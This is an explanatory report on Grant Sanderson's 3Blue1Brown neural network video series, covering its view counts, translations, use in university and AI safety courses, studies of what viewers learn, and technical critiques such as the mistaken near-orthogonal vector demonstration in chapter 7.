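# The audience and reception of 3Blue1Brown's neural network series

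## What the series is and how many people it has reached

3Blue1Brown is a YouTube channel on which Grant Sanderson explains mathematics with animations. It includes a series on neural networks, the kind of program that now recognises images and runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sanderson published the first four chapters in October and November 2017, using a small network that reads handwritten digits as the example throughout. He resumed the series in April 2024 with the first of three chapters on large language models, the networks that produce text.

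Sanderson studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford and uploaded the channel's first video in March 2015, near the end of his degree. He then worked for Khan Academy, a free online teaching organisation, mostly on multivariable calculus. He writes in *About* that 3Blue1Brown became his main work at the end of 2016. He makes almost all the animations with Manim, a Python library he wrote for the purpose. In an interview for *-e^iπ to Watch*, a series about video channels on the mathematics site The Aperiodical, he said that many of his topics are at early college level. He also said that he tries to find subjects that anyone with high-school mathematics can approach and that still interest professionals, but that he rarely succeeds.

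### The chapters

| Chapter | Title | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | But what is a neural network? | 5 October 2017 | The structure of a network that reads digits |
| 2 | Gradient descent, how neural networks learn | 16 October 2017 | Training as the lowering of an error |
| 3 | What is backpropagation really doing? | 3 November 2017 | How each example should change the network |
| 4 | Backpropagation calculus | 3 November 2017 | The same method in formulas |
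| 5 | Transformers, the tech behind LLMs | 1 April 2024 | The overall structure of a language model |
| 6 | Attention in transformers, step-by-step | 7 April 2024 | How words in a text affect one another |
| 7 | How might LLMs store facts | 31 August 2024 | The layers that may hold factual knowledge |

The dates come from the channel's own list of lessons, 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, but the chapter numbers in the table are YouTube's. The two numberings differ for part of the series because the channel's list includes an extra lesson, "Analyzing our neural network", as chapter 3. This makes the two backpropagation videos chapters 4 and 5, although the first transformer video also has "chapter 5" in its title.

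The four 2017 chapters last 19, 21, 14 and 10 minutes, or 64 minutes in all, according to *What are neural networks?*, a page from the Canadian research-computing consortium WestGrid. The later chapters are denser, and chapter 6 takes 26 minutes. The venture capital firm Amplify Partners helped fund chapter 1, while viewers fund the recent lessons directly.

Two companion videos appeared on 20 November 2024. One is a short introduction to language models for people who want no mathematics. The other, *Visualizing transformers and attention* (Sanderson, 2024), is a recorded talk for TNG Big Tech Day, a technology conference, and covers much of the same material as chapters 5 and 6. In 2025 the channel added a guest video by Welch Labs, another maker of animated explanations, on how programs generate images and video. Wang's study map for learners, *3Blue1Brown Deep Learning*, lists it as number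 eight in the series, but the channel's list of lessons leaves it out.

### The ideas the videos explain

Chapter 1 presents a neural network as a function, something that takes numbers in and gives numbers out. The input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers go in, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. Ten numbers come out, one for each digit, and the largest of them is the network's answer. Between input and output lie two layers of 16 simple units, or neurons. Each unit holds a single number, its activation, which depends on the whole layer before it. To find that number, the network multiplies every activation in the earlier layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more adjustable number (the bias) and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

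a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Each link between two units has its own weight, which makes 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights. The 42 biases bring the total to 13,002 adjustable numbers. Nobody sets these numbers by hand, and they start out random, so the network's answers are useless at first.

Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in the written version of chapter 3, describe learning as finding the weights and biases that minimise a cost function. The cost measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over many labelled examples. Gradient descent lowers the cost by repeatedly changing each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Each step replaces a weight w with w − η·∂C/∂w, where C is the cost and η is a small step size. The process ends at a local minimum, which may not be the lowest one.

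Gradient descent needs to know how the cost responds to each of the 13,002 numbers, and backpropagation is the method that works this out. It starts from the error at the output and moves back through the layers. For a weight in the last layer the reasoning has three links. The weight affects its unit's sum z, the sum affects the activation a, and the activation affects the cost, so the rates multiply:

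∂C/∂w = ∂z/∂w × ∂a/∂z × ∂C/∂a.

For earlier layers, the last factor combines the effects along every path through later units. Chapter 3 explains this without formulas, but viewers need some calculus for chapter 4 because it uses them.

The 2024 chapters apply the same methods to text. Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A chatbot picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, speak of words instead of tokens, and compare the process to completing a torn film script in which only the assistant's lines are missing. Training works as it does for digits. The model receives all but the last word of an example and predicts that word, then backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the true word slightly more likely. The difference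 is scale, since a large model has hundreds of billions of weights and the digit reader has 13,002. Further training on people's corrections turns the predictor of internet text into a helpful assistant.

Current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer first represents each token as an embedding, which is a long list of numbers (a vector). It then refines these vectors by repeating two operations many times. The first, attention, adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, so the vector for "bank" shifts towards the meaning "riverbank" if "river" appears nearby. The second passes each vector separately through a small network much like the one in chapter 1, where, according to chapter 7, a model may store facts. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last vector in the passage.

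### Views

Chapter 1 is the most-watched video on the channel. The latest dated count, in RDCO's *3Blue1Brown — But what is a neural network?* (2026), is 22.9 million views in April 2026. RDCO, or Ray Data Co, is a company that publishes its working notes. It has no special access to YouTube's data, but its figure is consistent with other counts. An undated copy of the YouTube entry for 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a neural network?*, probably from the same spring, shows 22,474,702 views. Earlier copies show 17 million in late November 2024, on Clip.Africa's *but what is a neural network?*, and 19 million in June 2025, on Upcarta. The second most-watched of the channel's videos listed on Upcarta, an explanation of Fourier series, had 18 million views at that time.

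Chapter 1 is gaining views faster than it used to. It averaged about 200,000 views a month from its release to November 2024, then gained between 4.9 and 5.9 million over the next seventeen months. The total is uncertain because a display of "17M" can mean anything from 17.0 to just under 18 million. The later rate is roughly 290,000 to 350,000 views a month, at least a third above the earlier average. Because that earlier average covers seven years, it is harder to tell whether the increase began in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, or in 2024, when the new chapters gave people a reason to go back to the first, though both probably helped.

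Chapter 6, on attention, had 3,344,243 views in mid-November 2025, according to *検索結果*, a Japanese copy of YouTube search results. It was nineteen months old, so it had averaged about 170,000 views a month, roughly 50 to 60 per cent of chapter 1's recent rate. This is a large audience for a 26-minute lesson on one component of a language model. In the same search results, a 40-minute video on the average shadow of a cube had taken more than three years to reach a similar number of views.

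Comparing views of chapters 1 and 4 would give a rough estimate of how many people who start the series go on with it, since the two were released only a month apart and chapter 4 makes little sense alone. The dated copies include chapters 1 and 6 but not chapter 4. Chapter 6 is a poor substitute because many of its viewers will have come straight from a search for "attention" without having seen the digit reader, and because a new video usually gets a disproportionate share of its views in its first weeks. The gap between the two chapters' viewing rates could reflect heavy losses along the way or two partly separate audiences.

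The totals for the whole channel are much larger:

| Date | Subscribers | Total channel views |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2023 | over 5 million | 350 million |
| 19 June 2025 | 7.38 million | 659.6 million |
| Mid-November 2025 | 7.87 million | – |
| 5 March 2026 | 8.15 million | 725 million |
| Autumn 2026 | 8.81 million | 806 million |

The 2023 subscriber figure is from The Aperiodical, and the view total beside it is from the Chinese Wikipedia article *3Blue1Brown*. The June 2025 row is from *3Blue1Brown YouTube Channel Stats* on vidIQ, which tracks channels daily. The March 2026 row is from a dated copy of the English Wikipedia article *3Blue1Brown*.

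Little of this comes from the neural network videos. In the thirty days to 19 June 2025 the channel gained 7.4 million views, and at its recent rate chapter 1 would account for 4 or 5 per cent of them. The totals also include shorts, which are brief clips from the long videos. Between August 2023 and June 2025 the channel gained 310 million views, or about 14 million a month, nearly twice the pace of June 2025. The first 2024 chapters came out in that period, but chapter 6's view count equals only about 1 per cent of the gain. The subscriber count is also a poor measure of the series' reach, because a subscriber may have come for calculus or puzzles.

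A view is one playback, so someone who plays chapter 3 four times before an exam adds four views, while a lecturer who shows it once to two hundred students adds one. The public count also doesn't show how many people watched to the end or understood the video.

The view count also depends on how YouTube counts playbacks. Jeff Geerling, who makes technology videos, reported in *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* (2025) that counted views from desktop computers fell sharply on many technology channels from about 10 August 2025. Some creators blamed the season and the videos themselves, while others pointed out that many channels showed the same sudden shift on desktop but not on phones or televisions. If the change affected 3Blue1Brown, many of whose viewers are students at a computer, the growth in chapter 1's count since then may understate the growth in actual views.

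### Other languages

Volunteers did the first translations. In the archived description of *But what is a neural network?* (2017), 3Blue1Brown invites viewers to write subtitles in their own language, or to check other people's, through a menu in the YouTube player. YouTube later withdrew that feature, and the channel replaced it with a public repository of captions, where DeepL or Google Translate produces a first draft and volunteers correct or approve it sentence by sentence. Older volunteer subtitles appear beneath the machine translation for comparison. Sanderson's friend Ben Eater has since built a website, Criblate, for the same kind of work. YouTube publishes approved translations as the official subtitles and credits the translator.

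YouTube is not available in China, so a small team of volunteers posts the videos with Chinese translations on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The account existed by April 2019, when Wikipedia's editors consulted it for their article. YouTube's count of 22.9 million views for chapter 1 does not include views on Bilibili.

There are also separate YouTube channels for other languages. The Japanese one, which translates and re-edits the videos under an official licence, had 246,000 subscribers in mid-November 2025, about 3 per cent of the main channel's 7.87 million. Its views are also counted separately. Sanderson does not let others upload dubbed copies, even well-meant ones, because they could carry advertising or edits that misrepresent the original. Unofficial versions are removed as copyright violations.

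Dubbing came to the main channel last. In early 2023 YouTube described a feature that lets one video carry several audio tracks. The video plays in the viewer's preferred language by default, and the viewer can choose another track in the settings. The captions repository records early trials of automatic dubbing in Korean and Spanish. Volunteers had to shorten many sentences for these trials so that each translated line would fit in the time of the English one.

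Sanderson explains in 3Blue1Brown's *Because why not make a booth at my own career fair?* that he began hiring independent translators directly in 2025, rather than using AI dubbing or professional studios. He wants narrators who know the mathematics and care about it, and a regional accent bothers him less than a narrator who sounds like they are reading from a teleprompter. The first languages included Spanish, French, Portuguese, Hindi and Russian. Sanderson's *About* page now also lists translators working in Japanese, Arabic and Korean, for a total of eight languages.

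Much of the catalogue still lacked a dub when he wrote, so all seven chapters may not be available in every language on that list. There is no separate public view count for each audio track, so playing chapter 1 in Hindi adds to the same total as playing it in English. The spread of dubbing since 2025 may partly explain why that total has grown faster.

### Outside YouTube

The American magazine Popular Mechanics featured the series on 6 October 2017, the day after chapter 1 came out, under the headline "A Nitty-Gritty Explanation of How Neural Networks Really Work".

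The channel's website has written versions of the lessons for people who would rather read. The page for chapter 1, *But what is a Neural Network?*, introduces the subject with the same handwritten digits as the video. Sanderson says the written versions often have interactive elements. Three interns, Josh Pullen, River Way and Vivek Verma, adapted the channel's videos into written and interactive formats in 2021, and Justin Sun adapted the short introduction to language models.

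Sanderson made that introduction for an exhibit at the Computer History Museum in California, according to the channel's description of the video, which *A video* (Saka, 2025) reproduces. The video runs for eight minutes (RDCO, *3Blue1Brown — Large Language Models explained briefly*, 2026) and had no commercial sponsor. Museum visitors are a different audience from people who search YouTube for "backpropagation", and the video is less demanding for them. It has no formulas and conveys scale through comparisons, such as the 2,600 years a person would need to read the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, without a break.

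Sanderson also draws crowds in person. On 17 February 2026 he spoke at the University of California, Santa Cruz, about high-dimensional spheres and why the geometry of many dimensions matters for language models, whose embeddings are points in high-dimensional space. The mathematics department had arranged the talk in under 48 hours. UC Santa Cruz's *Against all odds, popular math animator Grant Sanderson wooed into the redwoods* (2026) reports that hundreds of people came through heavy rain and filled the theatre, and dozens more stood outside, some listening from a hallway.

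## How universities and self-study programmes use the videos

University teachers mostly use the series as homework. Students watch some or all of the 2017 chapters before a class that covers something the videos leave out, such as programming.

*Introduction to Neural Nets*, a page for Wellesley College's course CS332, assigns chapter 1 up to 16:26, chapter 2 up to 16:35 and chapter 3 up to 12:27, about 45 minutes in all. Chapter 4, which covers the calculus, is optional. According to the page, the videos show the concepts in pictures before the mathematics, so students who skip chapter 4 miss the derivation but still get the idea.

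At a summer school in 2020, WestGrid asked participants to watch all four chapters before the next Zoom meeting. The videos introduced the class's later work in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. A year later, WestGrid gave each video its own lesson. In *What are neural networks & how do they learn?*, WestGrid tells students to keep watching chapter 1 past the acknowledgements, because the end introduces a function called ReLU. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In modern networks, it has largely replaced σ, the squashing function in chapter 1's formula. Wellesley's stopping time comes before this part, so its students have to learn about ReLU elsewhere.

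Simon Fraser University's *Neural Nets*, a set of course notes on the videos, adds practice questions with answers. In one, students count the weights and biases in a network with 40,000 inputs, two middle layers of 25 units each and 62 outputs. They apply the method from chapter 1, where the total is 13,002, to this new network and should get 1,002,175 weights and 112 biases. The notes also explain that the inputs have no biases because they are the grey values of the pixels.

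### Courses that use the newer material

Calvin University's course on generative AI, CS 376, uses the channel's material on language models. Students begin with the short introduction to language models, according to the spring 2025 schedule (*Week 1*). In week 3, on transformers, they read the channel's written lessons, though the instructor adds that they may prefer the video at the top. They are expected to know already how to train a simple network, which is the subject of the 2017 chapters.

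In the same week as this material, students at Calvin University calculate attention by hand on a worksheet, start a lab in which they program it themselves, and take a quiz. The quiz covers tokens, embeddings, text generation and attention, but requires only "basic intuition" for attention. Students who want to write a whole language model can go on to a coding lecture by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Calvin kept the same 3Blue1Brown readings in a later run of the course, apparently in spring 2026.

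### Platforms and reading lists

Some platforms offer the 2017 chapters as a small standalone course. KI-Campus, a German learning platform for AI, presents the four videos as a single item, in English, with a short biography of Sanderson. The publisher Manning offers *3Blue1Brown: Neural Networks*, a free edition that adds assessments and explanatory chapters from its own books. Manning asks for basic mathematics and some introductory knowledge of machine learning, although chapter 1 starts from the beginning. The edition's page lists 2.2 million subscribers for the channel, less than half the 2023 figure, so this edition is several years older than the 2024 chapters.

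Many other organisations simply recommend the videos. ACM SIGAI, the student AI group at Kansas State University, puts the playlist first on its "Learn" list, ahead of a PyTorch course and two Stanford courses. ErUM-Data-Hub, a German centre for data-intensive physics, includes it in a collection of learning materials and last edited the entry in June 2025. UMass Dartmouth lists chapters 1, 3 and 4 beside a lecture from the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, but omits chapter 2, on gradient descent, which chapter 3 builds on.

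A listing of this kind takes the organiser almost no effort, and readers do not have to watch the videos. It is weaker evidence of use than Wellesley's stopping times, which someone must have gone through the videos to choose.

### AI safety training

AI safety is the field that tries to make powerful AI systems behave as people intend. Its introductory courses attract people from many backgrounds, and several courses have used the series to teach the basics of machine learning before the main course begins.

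An early example is AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that Richard Ngo designed for an online programme run from Cambridge. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.) One cohort in 2021 had around 150 participants. The version from late that year included chapters 1 and 2 in the core readings for an optional "Week 0". Participants first read a short text by Ngo on machine learning, then watched chapter 1 for more detail on neural networks and chapter 2 for more on how training works. The two videos took 40 minutes in total.

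The *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), written for an AI safety fellowship, keeps Ngo's text and both videos, and adds chapter 3. Week 0 is still optional, and participants don't discuss it at the first meeting. Karpathy's 150-minute lecture on backpropagation appears under further reading.

MIT AI Alignment, a student group, relies on the series much more heavily. Its *Week 0* makes chapters 1 to 6, which take about two hours, the main resource and everything else optional, including the same lecture by Karpathy. The organisers call a solid understanding of the playlist "fully sufficient" for their two objectives, which are that participants can explain at a high level how neural networks are trained and describe the basic architecture of a transformer. These aims are deliberately modest because the reading group focuses on conceptual understanding, not hands-on skills. The group's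 *AI Safety Fundamentals* outline for spring 2026 again begins with self-paced material on neural networks, transformers and backpropagation, the subjects of those six chapters.

The series grew from a 40-minute supplement in Ngo's curriculum to the main introduction in MIT's. However, these are not independent endorsements. The 2025 fellowship and the MIT group also share an article on supervised learning, a five-minute video on self-supervised learning, a long tutorial on transformers and the Karpathy lecture. Organisers evidently borrow from one another's lists, and a video on an early list had a good chance of staying on later ones.

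BlueDot Impact, which took over Ngo's course, doesn't mention the series on the current page for its main technical course, *Technical AI Safety*. Applicants should already know the basics of how language models are trained, including the role of gradient descent. BlueDot sends those who don't to its own self-paced course, *AI Foundations*, which takes two hours, about as long as chapters 1 to 6 of the series.

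The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the series less prominence. Its June 2025 list of 67 resources, *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, draws on what its advisers most often recommend. 3Blue1Brown has no separate entry. Under Karpathy's course, 80,000 Hours notes that his YouTube videos can be great "intro-friendly resources", as can 3Blue1Brown's deep learning videos. Longer courses have full entries, including the one from ARENA, a programme that teaches deep learning for technical safety work.

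### Evidence of learning

A video's place on a syllabus shows that the instructor trusts it, but not that students learned from it, because the instructor chooses it before the class has watched it. Keeping the video for a second year is somewhat better evidence, since by then the instructor has seen how one class did. But Calvin's students also had a worksheet, a lab and lectures, so good quiz results wouldn't show how much the videos had helped.

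To measure how much people learn from the series, researchers would have to test them before and after watching, or compare them with similar people who hadn't watched. No study appears to have done either. Two studies tested people who had just watched part of the series, but they were designed to find out whether another way of teaching works better.

The first is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *How to Teach Machine Learning in an Engaging Way*. Liute (2024) showed about 16 minutes of chapter 1 to university students from outside computer science who reported no knowledge of neural networks. One group watched the video without breaks and then answered 14 practice questions. The other watched it in four parts of about four minutes each, with three or four of the same questions after each part. Both groups then saw the answers to the practice questions and took a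 six-question quiz that moved from simple recall to problem solving.

The group given the divided video scored an average of 3.83 out of 6, against 1.56 for the group given the whole video. The difference was statistically significant, but the sample was small, with 18 people in the first group and 23 in the second after exclusions. Participants also had nothing at stake. Only 13 of the 23 said they had watched the whole video, and two had skipped it entirely, while 15 of the 18 in the other group reported watching every part. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much people watched rather than how well they understood it. There was no test beforehand, so the thesis can't show how much either group learned. Still, the group given the whole video, as YouTube presents it, got only about a quarter of the questions right on average, which is a poor result even with practice questions after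 the video.

A second, larger study covers the 2024 chapters. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive web page where people can type a sentence and see how a small language model processes it. For the 2026 conference version of the paper, the researchers recruited beginners online and randomly assigned them to this tool, a popular illustrated blog post or 3Blue1Brown's transformer videos. They shortened each resource to about 30 minutes by cutting material that the later quiz wouldn't cover. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study and then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory. Of the 128 people who started, 90 remained after the researchers removed those who seemed not to have paid attention.

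People who used the tool answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly, significantly more than the video or blog groups. The video group scored about as low as the blog group, but rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did. Cho and colleagues suggest that this may be an "illusory understanding", in which a smooth, coherent story leaves people feeling that they have understood it even if they can't recall it afterwards. One viewer wrote that the material was "not confusing, but hard to retain". Several suggested quizzes or activities during the video, which is close to what Liute had tried.

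One reason for caution is that the researchers were testing their own tool, and two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning objectives were also co-authors. On individual questions, the tool had a clear advantage over the video only for the overall structure of a transformer, and a borderline one for attention. The quiz came straight after the session and left out the detailed mathematics, which Sanderson spends a lot of time on. Participants rated their own familiarity with AI and mathematics at the start but didn't take a knowledge test. The study is good evidence that this tool taught beginners more than the videos did in one sitting, but it doesn't show that the videos taught them little.

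A third experiment drew on the whole channel. In *Code2Video*, Chen, Lin and Shou (2025) developed a system in which language models write the code for short animated lessons, using the same kind of software as Sanderson. They divided 40 volunteers, mostly middle-school pupils, into five groups of eight. Each group watched one type of video and answered five questions on each of 20 topics. The group that watched 3Blue1Brown scored 78.8 per cent, and the group that watched the best machine-made videos scored 80.3 per cent. With eight people in each group, this difference is very weak evidence that the machine-made videos teach better.

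Completion rates differed more, at 36 per cent for 3Blue1Brown and 64 per cent for the machine-made videos. Sanderson's videos averaged 17 minutes and the others two, so twenty topics would have taken more than five and a half hours with his videos and 40 minutes with the others. The 3Blue1Brown group scored well although most viewings were incomplete, which suggests the questions were fairly easy or the volunteers already knew some of the answers. They also gave Sanderson's videos the highest marks for presentation.

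*Manim for STEM Education* (2025) cites a 2023 pilot study in which animations made with Manim, the software Sanderson wrote, helped engineering students understand abstract ideas in a course on signals. Those animations had a different author and subject, so the finding is stronger evidence for this kind of animation than for the neural network series.

In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), Bodonhelyi, Thaqi and colleagues tested viewers before and after they watched another lecture video on neural networks. Some viewers also had a chatbot that could answer questions about the video as they watched. The researchers ran the experiment with 25 university students and again with 80 people recruited online. Viewers with the chatbot learned more than those who only watched, and the advantage was concentrated among younger people and students.

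## What practitioners praise and what they criticise

Programmers praised the attention chapter within days of its release in April 2024. Simon Willison, a software developer with a long-running blog, called it "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere". He didn't say what made it clear, but the pictures led him to look for the software used to make them, which is how he found Manim.

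Commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, gave more reasons that month. One, abotsis, credited the animations, especially their timing, because the shapes unfold and contract as Sanderson talks about them. A second, bjornsing, liked that Sanderson doesn't hide the complexity, and that he says what he thinks each computation is for, which leaves less room for misreading. Another, bilsbie, had never had much trouble with the algorithm but now saw for the first time why it works. Xcelerate, who has a background in quantum chemistry, saw parallels between transformers and quantum mechanics.

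One commenter, seydor, disagreed and found another channel, CodeEmporium, simpler. Seydor argued that since nobody has a good explanation of why transformers work, it may be better to present the mechanism and leave the interpretation to the viewer. This objection to the habit bjornsing praised has some force. In the chapter's main example, adjectives pass their meaning to nouns, and Sanderson (2024) says in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* that he made the example up. What a trained model does at this step is much harder to interpret. The example shows what the computation could do, but a viewer who misses the warning may think it shows what trained models have been found to do.

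These comments come from people who chose to write, and who report feeling that they understood. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, viewers of the transformer videos also felt that they understood, but did poorly on the quiz.

Researchers have also used 3Blue1Brown as a standard. In the Code2Video experiment, Chen, Lin and Shou judged their machine-made lessons against the channel's. The comparison covered the channel's mathematics in general, so it is only indirect praise for the neural network chapters.

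### The digit network

In chapter 1, Sanderson justifies the network's two middle layers by suggesting that units in the first might respond to short edges, and units in the second to loops and long lines made of those edges. The output layer would then only need to learn which shapes make up each digit.

3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* shows that the trained network does not pick out edges as expected. The video displays the weights leading into the first middle layer as small pictures, which look almost random, with a few loose blobs. The network still classifies about 96 per cent of new images correctly, but when Sanderson feeds it random noise, it answers "5" as confidently as it would for a real 5. He attributes this to the training, which used only clean, centred digits and did not reward uncertainty.

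He also points out that nothing in the training uses the fact that some pixels are next to others. If someone shuffled the 784 pixels of every image in the same way, no person could read the digits, but the network would learn just as well as before because every pixel is linked to every unit in the next layer. Edges depend on which pixels are neighbours, so this design has no built-in tendency to look for them.

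Sanderson is open about this. In the written version of chapter 1, 3Blue1Brown calls the edges a "hope" and promises to return to the question after training. In chapter 2, the answer is "not at all". Sanderson defends the network as technology of the 1980s and 1990s that people need to understand before they move on to better designs. That is reasonable, but anyone who stops after chapter 1 hears the explanation about edges and not the result. The same is true of anyone who follows UMass Dartmouth's list, which leaves out chapter 2.

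At the end of chapter 2, Lisha Li, who did her doctoral research on the theory of deep learning, discusses whether networks memorise their training examples or find structure in them. The video's description links to the three papers she refers to.

The squashing function σ was already out of date in 2017. Its slope, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), is never more than 1/4 and falls to about 0.00005 at x = 10. Backpropagation multiplies in one such slope for every layer (the factor ∂a/∂z in chapter 4's formula), so across ten layers the slopes alone shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size. Li explains at the end of chapter 1 that where the curve is flat, changing a weight has almost no effect and training becomes slow, which is why ReLU replaced σ. The older function still works well enough in the digit network, which has only two middle layers, and its outputs between 0 and 1 suit Sanderson's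 picture of units that light up.

The written version oversells ReLU. 3Blue1Brown writes that with ReLU, "wiggling the weights always gives useful feedback", but this is true only while the weighted sum is positive. For negative sums ReLU's slope is zero, so a unit whose sum is negative for every training example stops learning.

### The attention chapter

Attention uses three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. The model computes each by multiplying the token's embedding by a matrix, which is a grid of weights. It then scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A high score marks the second token as relevant to the first. The model turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, weights the other tokens' values by those shares,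 and adds them to the first token's vector.

Sanderson says little about word order. He mentions that a token's vector also records the token's position in the text, and that there is much more to say about how. In the Hacker News thread, justanotherjoe complained that this had been the most puzzling part of transformers. Another commenter, bilsbie, who had once got stuck on the same topic in another video and felt unable to go on, praised the chapter for leaving out such details.

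The gap matters because the scores alone take no account of order. If the vectors held no positions, "fluffy" would score the same for "creature" whether it came just before that word or a hundred words earlier. The model blocks each token from taking in later ones, which separates before from after but doesn't measure distance. Sanderson imagines a noun asking whether any adjectives are "sitting in front of me", and the answer depends on position. The first transformer solved this by adding waves of many lengths to the embeddings. In justanotherjoe's comparison, they work like the minutes, hours and months of a date, each of which repeats more slowly than the one before. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their embeddings no longer contain that information. Chapter 7 doesn't return to the subject, and the series never explains how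 a model tells "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

Sanderson also uses the term "attends to" backwards, though this doesn't change the calculation. When the key of "fluffy" matches the query of "creature", he writes that "fluffy" attends to "creature". Researchers say that the token with the query attends to the token with the key, so "creature" attends to "fluffy".

#### The value matrix

The treatment of the value matrix confused some people who already knew the code. In GPT-3 an embedding has 12,288 entries. A matrix that turns one such vector into another would need

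12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights,

or about 151 million. GPT-3 has 96 attention heads in each layer, which are copies of the mechanism that run side by side with different weights, and each would need its own matrix of this size. Sanderson therefore splits the matrix into two factors. The first reduces the embedding to 128 numbers and the second expands these back to 12,288, which takes

2 × 12,288 × 128 = 3,145,728 weights.

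This is about a fiftieth of the full matrix, but it limits a head to changing a vector in at most 128 independent directions.

Most code has no second factor for each head. It has a small value matrix per head, which is the same as Sanderson's first factor, and a single large output matrix for the whole layer. The code joins the 96 short results h₁ to h₉₆ end to end, which gives 96 × 128 = 12,288 numbers, and multiplies them by the output matrix W. To see that the two descriptions agree, cut W into 96 vertical strips, each 128 columns wide. By the rules of matrix multiplication,

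W × (h₁, h₂, …, h₉₆) = W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + W₉₆h₉₆.

Each strip is the second factor of one head. Expanding every value vector and then taking the weighted sum gives the same result as taking the weighted sum first and expanding once. The number of weights also matches, since 96 strips of 12,288 × 128 contain 150,994,944 weights. Together, the strips form the layer's one full-sized square matrix, which is divided among its heads.

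The chapter is correct. Sanderson warns that his names for the factors are unconventional and papers write this differently. In the thread, the commenter thomasahle found his version much more intuitive. Another, imjonse, had seen only the other form in code and found Sanderson's confusing, but then noticed that he explains the difference near the end of the video.

#### Predicting from the last vector

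Sanderson says in the chapter that the model uses only the last vector in the sequence to predict the next token. In the Hacker News thread, rollinDyno asked whether a single vector could hold a whole novel, and evolvingstuff answered that the video was wrong on this point, because the prediction depends on all the earlier vectors.

Both statements are true, but they apply to different stages. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by one more matrix and turns the result into probabilities, without using any other vector. By then, attention in every layer has added information from the earlier tokens to that vector, so the prediction depends on the whole text. Only the last position can be used this way, because each token takes in information only from itself and earlier tokens.

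Sanderson makes the same point with a murder mystery that breaks off at "Therefore the murderer was". The vector for "was" starts out representing just that word, and must end up holding whatever in the book helps identify the murderer. As vanjajaja1 noted in the thread, it only needs to hold what helps predict the next word, not the whole novel. GPT-3 could not have taken in a real novel, because it was limited to 2,048 tokens, or a few pages.

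Two commenters in the thread also discussed how much memory the grid of scores needs. The grid has a row and a column for every token, so it grows with the square of the text's length. The commenter tylerneylon took this to mean that a computer must store the whole grid, but danielhanchen replied that a method called Flash Attention works through it in tiles and never stores all of it. Memory use then grows only in proportion to the text's length, although the number of calculations still grows with the square.

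### Ten thousand vectors in 100 dimensions

Chapter 7, *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson, 2024), contains a more serious mistake. Sanderson first shows how one unit could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, by switching on only when a vector represents both "Michael" and "Jordan". He then adds that in practice single units very rarely stand for one clean idea. A model may instead give each idea its own direction in the space of embeddings. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but if they only need to be nearly perpendicular, the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

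Sanderson illustrated this in the video by starting with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and having a program nudge them apart. His plot seemed to show every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart.

No such arrangement exists. Give all N vectors length 1 and put their dot products in a table with N rows and N columns. Each vector's product with itself is 1, so the diagonal adds up to N. Because the vectors lie in d dimensions, the table has at most d eigenvalues other than zero (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its special directions). The eigenvalues also add up to N, so their squares add up to at least N²/d. For a table of this kind, that sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. Taking away the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the N(N − 1) entries that remain gives

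average squared dot product ≥ (N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

This is the Welch bound. For N = 10,000 and d = 100, the right-hand side is about 0.0099, so at least one pair must have a dot product with an absolute value of 0.0995 or more. The vectors in that pair are at least 5.7 degrees from perpendicular.

Solving the formula for the number of vectors gives an upper limit on how many could pass Sanderson's test. A deviation of one degree from 90 degrees allows a dot product of up to 0.0175, and at most 103 vectors in 100 dimensions can meet that limit. The looser range of 85 to 95 degrees, which Sanderson mentions before the demonstration, allows at most 412.

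Sanderson has since corrected the demonstration in the written lesson. His program barely penalised pairs of vectors that pointed in almost the same or opposite directions, so it pushed some pairs into those positions, where they were hard to see at the edges of the plot. He calls them "a few pairs", but the bound implies that there were at least 480,000, about one in every hundred. He also says that 100,000 vectors would not fit, but neither would the 10,000 in the demonstration.

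The wider point still holds in larger spaces. Suppose the vectors are chosen one at a time, with no dot product allowed to exceed ε. Each vector rules out the directions too far from perpendicular to it, which are at most 2e^(−dε²/2) of all directions. Another vector can be added until the excluded parts cover every direction, so at least ½e^(dε²/2) vectors fit. With GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions and a tolerance of five degrees (ε = 0.087), that is more than 10¹⁹ vectors.

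This agrees with figures from a viewer, Nick Yoder, which Sanderson added to his correction. Yoder estimated that GPT-3's space can hold well over 40 billion vectors, and probably more than 10¹⁷. Yoder also wrote that, for a tolerance of one degree, nothing interesting happens below 250,000 dimensions. The formula puts the change at a somewhat lower number, with room for at least two million vectors in 100,000 dimensions, but in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions it guarantees no more than the ordinary 12,288 vectors.

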